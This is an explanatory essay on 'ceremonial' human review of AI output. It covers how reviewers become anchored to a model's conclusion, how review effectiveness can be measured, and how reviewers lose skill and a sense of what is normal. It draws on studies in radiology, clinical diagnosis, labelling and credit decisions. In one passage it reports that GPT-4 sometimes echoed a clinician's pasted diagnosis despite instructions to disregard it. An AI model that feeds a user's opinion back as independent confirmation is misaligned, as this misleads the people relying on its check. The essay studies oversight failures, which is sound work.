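# Ceremonial human review: how reviewers of AI work stay accountable but stop judging independently

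## What makes a review ceremonial

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced and is accountable for the result. Hospitals, banks, public offices and software companies rely on it, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Review can fail even when the reviewer is still in place and signing off.

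For example, a language model might go through a small firm's accounts and draft a memo recommending that a bank refuse the firm a loan. A credit officer reads the memo, finds it sensible and approves it. The software logs her name and the time, and if the firm complains, she has to explain the refusal. The log entry would look the same whether she had worked through the accounts herself or read only the memo. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, an approval record does not necessarily show whether the reviewer evaluated anything independently.

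A review is ceremonial when the reviewer stays formally accountable but adds no independent judgement. Independent judgement means reaching a verdict from the evidence that could have differed from the conclusion under review, and this possibility matters more than whether the verdict did differ.

Ceremonial review differs from having no review because the applicant, the auditor and the officer's managers all count on a check that did not happen. Nobody would count on one if the bank let the model's refusals go out unsigned, which is a reasonable choice for some kinds of work. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that machines should act without case-by-case approval where people can quickly undo the action and an independent check exists, with an audit of a sample afterwards.

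Carelessness is another matter again. A careless officer forms a view of her own, but a poor one, because she skimmed the accounts or wanted to go home. Her verdict can still part company with the memo. A ceremonial reviewer may be conscientious, spend twenty minutes on every line and still finish exactly where the memo put her. (The border is blurry: an officer who gets careless enough also ends up adding nothing.)

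Ceremonial review is hardest to detect from outside when the model is nearly always right, because a reviewer who works everything out from the evidence will also nearly always agree with it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make the same point in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* about workflows in which people approve most outputs unchanged. They say this pattern fits both a strong model and ceremonial review, and that organisations should not confuse the two.

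### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Two psychological tendencies, automation bias and anchoring, pull a reviewer towards the machine's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Anchoring is the tendency for a value or answer already seen to influence later judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists both among the obstacles to overseeing AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. The two overlap, but anchoring can happen with any answer the reviewer sees before judging, including a colleague's, while automation bias depends on the source being a machine the reviewer has come to trust.

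Neither tendency is visible in a log, so an organisation that wants to know whether its reviews work has to look at what reviewers object to. It can start with three measures. The catch rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer objects to, and the false objection rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer objects to. Discrimination is the catch rate minus the false objection rate, and a value of zero means that the reviewer is as likely to object to a correct item as to a wrong one.

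Suppose the model drafts 1,000 decisions and 20 of them are wrong. One reviewer objects to 30 decisions, of which 16 are wrong and 14 are correct. A second reviewer objects to 30 decisions picked at random, which on average include 0.6 wrong decisions and 29.4 correct ones. A third approves everything.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False objection rate | Discrimination | Approval rate | Share of verdicts that are right |
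|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to 16 wrong and 14 correct items | 80% | 1.4% | 0.79 | 97% | 98.2% |
| Objects to 30 items at random | 3% | 3% | 0 | 97% | 95.1% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 98.0% |

The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one lets 4 errors through and the other about 19, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how well someone reviews. A high rate isn't a bad sign in itself, since a flawless reviewer of this batch would approve 98%.

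The last column can also mislead, because when errors are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how good the model is. Someone who approves everything gives the right verdict 98.0% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the reviewer who catches four errors in five.

The calculation should include the false objection rate because a reviewer who rejects every memo has a perfect catch rate but a discrimination of zero. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes this idea in its account of effective oversight. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails. At the next, the person detects errors and decides whether to override the system. The most demanding level requires the person to intervene on bad outputs while leaving good ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would separately.

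Measuring these figures is harder than defining them. Twenty errors is a small sample, so a reviewer who catches 16 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Somebody also has to know which 20 items were wrong, and in some work people disagree about what "wrong" means. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. Women's selection rate is 75% of men's, which breaches the system provider's own fairness threshold. It is unsettled whether the person overseeing the system at the employer must accept that threshold. If she does not have to, her approval of the shortlist can't be counted as a catch or a miss until someone decides what fairness requires.

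### A stricter test of independence

A reviewer can discriminate well and still not judge independently. Suppose the model labels each of the 1,000 memos with a confidence level, marks 30 as "low confidence", and is wrong on 16 of those 30. A reviewer who objects to exactly those 30 memos, without opening the accounts, has an 80% catch rate, a 1.4% false objection rate and a discrimination of 0.79, the same as the first reviewer. But this reviewer has only repeated the model's confidence labels, which a one-line filter could do.

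To exclude this, compare only cases on which the AI's output and stated confidence are the same, and check whether the reviewer's verdict still carries information about the truth. In the notation of information theory the condition is:

I(R;Y|A) > 0

R is the reviewer's verdict, approve or object. Y is whether the item is actually correct or wrong. A is everything the AI supplied, both its output and its stated confidence. The vertical bar means "given", so the comparison is among cases with the same A. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is never negative, and it is zero when knowing the verdict doesn't help in guessing the truth. The reviewer who follows the confidence label scores zero because he objects to every low-confidence memo and to none of the rest, so his verdict never varies among memos with the same label.

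*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the expert's prediction and the real outcome are independent given the inputs available to an algorithm. Taking the algorithm's own prediction as the input gives the case described here, and the conditional mutual information is zero exactly when the null hypothesis is true.

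The procedure pairs cases whose inputs are as alike as possible. Within each pair, a coin toss decides whether to swap the expert's two predictions. Repeating this many times produces a large set of shuffled records, whose errors are then compared with the expert's real error. Swapping should make little difference if the expert adds nothing beyond the inputs. But if the real record has a lower error than almost all the shuffled ones, the expert is drawing on something that the inputs lack.

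Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians who decide whether to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but their decisions carried information that the score lacked. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can therefore still be useful, because the two make different mistakes. A reviewer with little access to additional information may add less. A physician can talk to the patient, while a credit officer whose screen shows only the memo has far fewer ways to learn something that is missing from the model.

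In practice no two memos are identical, so an auditor has to decide which cases count as the same. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) and *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) propose grouping cases that no algorithm in a given class can distinguish, then checking whether the human's predictions still vary with the outcome within a group. The first also suggests using the result to decide whether to automate the task.

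The condition describes a run of cases, so it cannot show whether a single sign-off was ceremonial. A reviewer who reliably objects to correct memos and approves wrong ones also counts as informative, because their decisions carry plenty of information about the truth, with the sign reversed. Anyone using the test should therefore also check discrimination, which would be negative for such a reviewer.

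Ghanem proposes a related measure of how independent a particular reviewer is from a particular machine. It is the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors divided by their miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the credit officer misses 20% of planted errors but 60% of the model's, the ratio is 3, meaning the officer and the model tend to fail on the same cases. Ghanem expects the ratio to rise when the reviewer reads the machine's verdict first, but he offers this as a hypothesis with indirect support and reports no new experiment.

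### What recent papers say is missing

Several papers from 2026 describe this failure under different names and differ on what the review lacks. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, distinguishes "ceremonial" review, which is formal sign-off, from "substantive" review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. It finds that the literature repeatedly refers to a human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority. According to the paper, sign-off becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or when the output is fluent enough.

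Kasneci and Kasneci define "fictional human oversight" as supervision on paper by someone who lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. Such a reviewer may not have enough time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar "illusion of human control", which arises when an organisation gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so.

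*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), which looks at academic peer review, treats a review as ceremonial when the reviewer lacks ownership of its judgements, meaning that they don't understand them or couldn't defend them. A record of which sentences an AI wrote cannot show whether the reviewer has this ownership, because they may have adopted a machine-drafted criticism after real thought or signed it unread.

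*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that the reviewer's position in the workflow can make a review ceremonial. A reviewer who approves only an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong value in a later step, and one who sees every step may miss the important one among hundreds, though both count as a human in the loop.

These accounts differ on which reviews are ceremonial. An officer with enough time, full access to the accounts and real authority to refuse falls outside the Kasnecis' definition, yet she adds nothing if she reads the memo first and always ends up following it. An officer who questions every memo line by line looks substantive by Chaturvedi and colleagues' description, but her objections may still be unrelated to the errors. Defining ceremonial review by what the verdict adds covers both officers, but it requires someone to find out which items were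 wrong.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a stricter view, treating the approvals of a person who reviewed three hundred proposals a day from an AI agent as evidence that the oversight design failed. The two-reviewer example is a reason for caution, since approvals without known errors are not evidence either way, though a load of three hundred a day is grounds for suspicion. The book's argument about responsibility is stronger. Under European data protection law, the organisation remains accountable, so a reviewer who lacks the information and authority to stop a harmful action is there to absorb blame, a position Elish named the "moral crumple zone". According to the book, no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal and its reviewer. This literature hardly mentions the person whom the decision affects, as Ji (2026) complains in *The Illusion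 of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*.

It is unclear how common ceremonial review is. The Kasnecis do not estimate its prevalence, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found that studies of oversight mostly use simulated conditions and rarely measure how often reviewers override deployed systems.

### How the mechanisms differ and combine

A reviewer can stop contributing in at least four ways. One is seeing the AI's conclusion before forming a view, which shapes the reviewer's reasoning on that case. This can happen even to a rested expert on the first item of the morning. Another is losing contact with the ordinary cases that make up most of the work, which over months erodes the reviewer's sense of what normal looks like.

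Selection instead changes which cases reviewers see, without changing how they think. A router, the rule or model that decides which cases a person sees, may pass on only exceptions, which are cases it has marked as unusual, uncertain or risky. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewer, as well as on the reviewer's competence, although its small experiment did not observe reviewers' decisions. Finally, reviewers pay less attention after a long run of approvals in which errors are rare. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one prompt after another until they no longer look closely at what they are approving.

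A remedy for one of these mechanisms can strengthen another. Suppose the bank's officers cannot keep up with the memos, so the bank sends them only the uncertain ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for a similar approach to AI agents, in which only higher-impact or uncertain actions would go to a person. The officers have a shorter queue and are less tired, but they no longer see ordinary loans, so they have less to compare an odd-looking file with. They rely more on the memo's recommendation and approve it. The bank takes those approvals as a sign that the model is doing well and sends the officers even fewer cases. This sequence is an inference from the separate mechanisms, not an observed case, but Mitchell and colleagues warn of a comparable loop in AI development, where training on human feedback can reinforce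 oversight that has already degraded.

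## Seeing the conclusion before forming a view

Suppose the credit officer opens the model's memo before the firm's accounts, and the first thing she learns is that it recommends refusing the loan. She can still read all the accounts and disagree, but she will read them with an answer already in mind.

The answer gives her a starting point. If the memo puts the firm's risk of default at 30%, she considers whether 30% looks too high or too low, whereas an officer with only the accounts would have to work out a figure. This effect is called anchoring. A competent model's answer is nearly always plausible, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) notes that people are especially prone to anchoring when the first answer is plausible.

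The memo also changes what she asks. She tends to look for a reason to reject the recommendation instead of asking what the accounts show. A borderline file may offer no strong reason either way, so she could approve or refuse a loan on the same accounts, depending on what the memo recommended.

When she does look for reasons, she starts with the ones in the memo. It mentions falling cash reserves, so she confirms that they have fallen and counts this as a check. A study of mammogram reading found a similar change in how people look at images. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that the median share of cancers radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Their eyes also settled less often, and for less time, on those images.

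By the time the officer reads the memo, the model has already selected the evidence. A memo on eighty pages of accounts might quote six figures. The officer can check all six, find them accurate and never reach the page about a new contract that would restore the firm's cash.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how much it matters whether people read a summary before or after the material it summarises. Their 278 participants imagined buying four products for a friend and rated each one after reading the seller's description. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order, and rated the product again after each. The researchers reversed the tone of some summaries so that they contradicted the reviews.

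The summary influenced participants more when they read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, which could displace a first impression left by the summary. This is mildly encouraging for the credit officer, if she goes on to read the accounts. But the accounts take longer to read than a few customer reviews, and participants often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them.

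This step-by-step account is partly inferred, because most experiments record only the reviewer's final answer. They show how far people follow a wrong conclusion, but not at which step their reasoning went wrong.

### Experts who follow wrong answers

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

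| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that these figures come from a simulated AI, so they don't carry over directly to a hospital. They also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping people who would have struggled alone.

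*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that does include unaided reading. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable when working alone but only 23.3% when they saw the AI's marking. The rate fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected readers completely here and only partly in the mammography experiment, though each figure in the aneurysm study is based on only 30 readings.

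The effect also occurs outside medicine. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system, and wrong help affected their judgements. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same face, and their performance dropped steeply whenever the AI was wrong. Their answers there had no consequences, which may have made them readier to agree with the AI.

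### Experiments that change the order

Testing whether seeing the conclusion early is the problem requires showing some people the AI's answer at once and having others record their own first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) did this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each image. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

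When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start called the finding present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer before seeing it. Each figure has a standard error of 3 points, so the gap is suggestive at best. The way the flags worked provides better evidence. The AI flagged every finding it had at least 60% confidence in, and radiologists could also see the confidence level. They therefore had nearly the same information about a finding at 59% as about one at 61%, except that the second was flagged with a red triangle.

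Yet at that threshold the chance that a radiologist called the finding present rose by 24 percentage points in the group that saw the AI immediately, and by 11 points in the group that answered first. The second group hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the AI, so its 11-point rise presumably reflects differences between the findings. The triangle would then account for roughly 13 of the first group's 24 points.

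The effect was largest where the evidence was ambiguous. For findings on which radiologists often disagree, the two groups called flagged items present 73% and 64% of the time. For other findings, the gap was close to zero. It was also small for findings that need urgent care (67% against 65%), perhaps because radiologists checked them more thoroughly.

It is less clear whether judging first made the radiologists better reviewers. A radiologist whose final judgment differs from the AI's has in effect objected to its answer, so the results give catch rates and false objection rates. The figures below cover the findings that experts disagree about least, where it is easiest to tell who was right.

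| Order | Catch rate | False objection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer shown with the image | 62% | 4% | 0.58 |
| Provisional answer first | 66% | 6% | 0.60 |

The group that answered first caught slightly more of the AI's errors and also objected to slightly more of its correct answers. The difference in discrimination was 0.02, which is too small to interpret with so few radiologists. Across all findings, the two groups were 91% and 90% accurate, and the AI alone was 94% accurate.

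*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial, in which 70 clinicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with the help of a version of GPT-4 set up for the purpose. Some read the model's analysis before giving their own, and scored 85% on average. The others answered first, and their average score rose from 75% to 82% after they saw the model's analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points.

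On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a patient would notice, clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first. This is evidence against judge-first order, but the model in this trial was good. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as either group, so a clinician who simply followed it would usually have gained. The average scores don't show which order is safer when the model is wrong, and organisations pay reviewers to catch those cases.

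Earlier experiments, mostly with lay participants, also conflict. Fogliato and colleagues cite one that found marginal gains from asking people for their own prediction first, one that found no effect and one that found less reliance on wrong advice. Whether people see an AI's answer before or after forming their own affects how often they agree with it, at least on ambiguous cases, but nobody has shown that changing the order reliably improves their accuracy.

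Having the reviewer judge before she sees the AI's conclusion has another benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. Her provisional answer records what she thought before the AI could influence her, which her approval rate doesn't show.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

Anchoring can make a review fail even when a person, rather than an AI, reached the conclusion. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. A computer search of the FBI's records produced 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner compared the prints and concluded that the one from the bag was Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the match, and a supervisor agreed.

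In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed expert then also attributed the print to him. The Spanish police matched it to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free after two weeks in custody.

A 2006 review by the US Justice Department's Inspector General found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards. Once they had seen real similarities, Mayfield's clear print led them to find further details in the blurred print from the bag. The verifying examiner also knew that a colleague had already made the identification, as was normal procedure at the FBI laboratory at the time.

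How much protection three successive checks give depends on whether the examiners judge independently. If they do, and each misses one false match in ten, all three would miss a given false match one time in a thousand. If the second and third follow the first, all three would miss it one time in ten. The real case lies somewhere between, because the two prints were unusually similar and an examiner who knew nothing of the earlier verdict might have made the same mistake.

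### Labels that carry the model's own suggestions

Organisations often test an AI system by comparing its answers with answers that people have approved. If those people saw the system's answers first, the test partly compares the system with itself.

Schroeder and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations, some about health and vaccination in New York. The New York set had 200 excerpts and 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, and others saw labels proposed by GPT-4 or by Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta.

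The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people saw no suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. All five people agreed on 8% of labels when they worked unaided, and on 38% when GPT-4's suggestions were already highlighted. Reviewers who have all read the same suggestion will tend to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

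The researchers then scored the models against both sets of labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it found.

| Model | F1 against unaided people's labels | F1 against labels from people who saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, and only the standard they were compared against had changed. The findings about the community also changed. People working unaided found 4 excerpts in which residents based vaccine decisions on data, while people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

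Some of the new labels may have been better, since labelling requires interpretation and crowdworkers miss things. We can't tell from the higher score, because it would have risen whether the suggestions improved people's judgement or only replaced it. Participants felt more confident with suggestions. They were no faster, although those who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about them. Experts might be less swayed by suggestions than crowdworkers, but the study didn't test this.

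Contaminated labels would make the bank's measures of review unreliable. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 memos are wrong, and a second officer checks them all to find the errors. She reads each memo before looking at the accounts and spots only 8 of the 20. The model's error rate then appears to be 0.8% instead of 2%. If the first officer objected to the same 8, the first officer's catch rate appears to be 100% instead of 40%. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam suggests that buyers of AI systems ask vendors whether their reviewers judged the raw outputs independently or started from a model's suggestions. Asking this would expose the problem, at least if the vendor kept a record.

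### When explanations help

An explanation meant to help the reviewer find flaws in the AI's reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that a language model's answer was accurate. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work in which manipulated explanations led people to make unfair decisions.

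*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on language models as a source of second opinions in medicine, describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations of the AI's output didn't remove the effect.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to scrutinise the answer, according to an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. If the credit memo cites the page showing that reserves fell by 40%, the officer can check the claim in seconds. If it contains three pages of general reasoning about the firm's prospects, she would need the accounts to assess it, and might as well have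 started with them.

An explanation that is easy to check helps the officer find a false statement in the memo, but it won't help her find the new contract, which is on a page the memo never mentions. She has to read the source to catch an omission like that.

### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing is a more direct remedy. The interface makes people engage with the problem before they can accept the AI's answer, for instance by hiding the answer until they ask for it, delaying it, or requiring a provisional decision first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 participants. The designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited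 more.

The size of the benefit probably depends heavily on the task. In the veterinary experiment, the catch rate was 66% when reviewers had to give a provisional answer and 62% when they didn't, a difference within the margin of error. The added time also varies. Fogliato and colleagues describe forcing methods in general as effective but slower, yet their own two groups both averaged about 190 seconds per image. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, judging first took 57 seconds longer per case, which could be chance. When the researchers excluded six clinicians who hadn't followed the instructions, judging first added 92 seconds to a baseline of about ten and a half minutes.

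The veterinary radiologists still disliked answering first. Those who did found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated it much lower for speed (2.5 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale), even though they had lost no time. They had to reopen each image after finishing it. Everett and colleagues' clinicians had no such complaint, and about 95% in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, which may explain some of their enthusiasm. They also got a written comparison of their reasoning with the model's, while the radiologists got a row of flags.

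### What a provisional view leaves unsolved

A reviewer can give a provisional answer without thinking. The screen in the veterinary experiment set every finding to "no" with a likelihood of 0% by default, and about three quarters of the recorded likelihoods stayed at 0%. Most findings were absent, so many of those answers may have been sincere, but Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have bothered to change the default. A credit officer in a hurry could click "refuse", open the memo and adopt its conclusion, and the log would then show a judgement she never made.

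The opposite failure is clinging to one's first answer. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers after seeing the AI, about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. Their reluctance to change made them less accurate. Each finding is either present or absent, so when a radiologist and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The published accuracy was 94% for the AI and 90% for this group, and they still differed on 11% of findings at the end, so the AI must have been right in roughly two out of three of those disagreements. A reviewer who never reconsiders stays independent, but the bank gets little benefit from the model.

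Reviewers don't always cling to their first answer. In a study by Everett and colleagues, clinicians' scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of nearly 150 cases and fell in 12 after they saw GPT-4's analysis. The clinicians had to state whether they were keeping or revising each response, and the model's comparison set out the points of disagreement. Either feature might explain why they changed their answers more than the radiologists did, though the tasks differ too much to be sure.

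Judging first can also bias the AI's answer. In the same trial, clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared on the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the model had. GPT-4 sometimes followed the clinician's view despite instructions to disregard it. An officer who types her provisional refusal into the same chat that will write the memo may therefore get her own opinion back and mistake it for confirmation. Running the model before she enters anything, and hiding the result until she has answered, avoids this.

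Showing the recommendation last also makes little difference if the reviewer never sees the original evidence. An officer might read the model's summary of the accounts, record a provisional view and only then see the recommendation. She would have followed the procedure correctly, but formed her view from facts the model selected.

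## Losing contact with ordinary cases

Reading the accounts before the memo helps a loan officer only if she can tell what the accounts mean, which she learned to do on ordinary cases. If the bank starts letting the model approve routine loans by itself, she no longer sees the firms that borrow and repay without trouble.

She learned from those firms what normal looks like. A toy shop's cash falls every autumn as it buys stock for Christmas, so a 40% drop in October wouldn't worry her, but the same drop at a dental practice would. Reading many files also gave her a rough idea of how often borrowers fail and how often the model's memos are wrong.

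She was getting practice and feedback too. Sometimes a firm she had doubts about repaid early, or one she had readily approved went bust, and she adjusted how she judged the next ones. After the change, the bank still records those outcomes, but she can no longer use them to correct a judgement she remembers making.

In experiments, people's sense of what is normal can shift within a single session. Skill probably fades more slowly, and an officer who joins after the change may never acquire it.

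### A standard that moves with the cases

People widen a category when examples of it become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found this in a series of experiments reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and by the end they were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students whose mix of dots stayed the same didn't change their judgements.

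The shift was hard to prevent. It occurred even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, when their share dropped suddenly instead of gradually, and when students were asked to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students seems to have weakened the effect without removing it.

Two further experiments used material closer to a reviewer's work. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see a threat in faces they had previously judged non-threatening. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Some were ambiguous, such as a plan to give people an itch-causing plant presented as a remedy for itching. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third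 to about 4%, and these students then rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

If the same thing happens at the bank, a better model could make its reviewers stricter. As bad memos became rarer, officers who still see every memo would start objecting to ones they would once have passed, and their false objection rate would rise.

A router that passes on mainly exceptions does the opposite, making problem files more common on the officer's screen. Levari and colleagues also tested this direction, raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% for 22 students. These students became less likely to call an in-between dot blue. By analogy, an officer who mostly reviews firms in serious trouble may start to regard a firm in moderate trouble as healthy.

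### Why feedback matters

In other research, people became less willing to report a target, such as a weapon in luggage, when targets were rare, which seems to contradict the dot experiments. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to whether people are told if each answer was right. They repeated the dot task online and analysed data from 51 participants, who each did it once with feedback and once without. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% partway through.

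After the drop, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue if they received no feedback, and fewer if they did. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are saying "yes" and try to keep the rate steady, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. Participants' ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same, and only their threshold for calling a dot blue changed.

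A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a firm it refused would have repaid. Its credit officer is therefore in a position closer to that of the participants without feedback, unless a manager regularly tells her which of her objections were mistaken. In that case she might instead let more bad memos through.

The results probably apply to some parts of her work better than others. The students had no written standard for blue, while a bank can set a limit on a firm's debts relative to its earnings, and that limit stays the same whatever cases she reviews. Drift is more likely where no written rule settles the question, such as whether a firm's explanation for a bad year is plausible. The ethics experiment involved judgements of that kind, but its participants were students reading proposals of about 25 words, with no AI recommendation and nothing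 at stake, so it doesn't show how far an experienced officer would drift over months.

### Bainbridge's argument

A moving standard could affect even a reviewer whose skills are intact. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that the skills also decline. She wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched it.

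Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with a possibly arbitrary set of tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

Taking over a process requires skills the operator no longer uses. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so after a long period of watching, the same operator may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as an inexperienced one does.

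The operator's knowledge also suffers. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that operators develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. An operator also needs a picture of what the process is currently doing, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it.

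But the system usually hands over control because something unusual has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, but has had less practice than he would have had without the automation.

The problem remains if the operator only monitors. Staying alert is difficult, and he also has to judge decisions that the company gave to a computer because it makes them better than he does. Bainbridge thought the operator could at most decide whether the computer's decisions looked broadly acceptable, and asked on what basis he could do even that.

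She noted that the operators watching the automated plants of her day had once run plants by hand, and that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which the next generation of operators would not have. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

Much of this applies to the credit officer. If the model handles the ordinary loans, she comes to the difficult ones with less recent practice than she used to have. The parts about timing and physical control don't apply. She can usually spend an hour on a file, whereas a plant operator may have seconds. She also has a written record to study, which makes it easier to rebuild her picture of a case.

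*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier studies and examples, and it doesn't measure how fast skills decline. It does mention operators who seem to have resisted the decline. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process back to manual.

### What experts lose

Airline pilots are a good test because autopilots have flown most of their routine hours for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' skill at scanning the instruments and flying by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument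 had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

Reviewing relies mainly on that second kind of skill, so the result is worrying for the bank. But the researchers studied a small group of pilots at one point in time, and had no record of how well they had done before they relied on automation.

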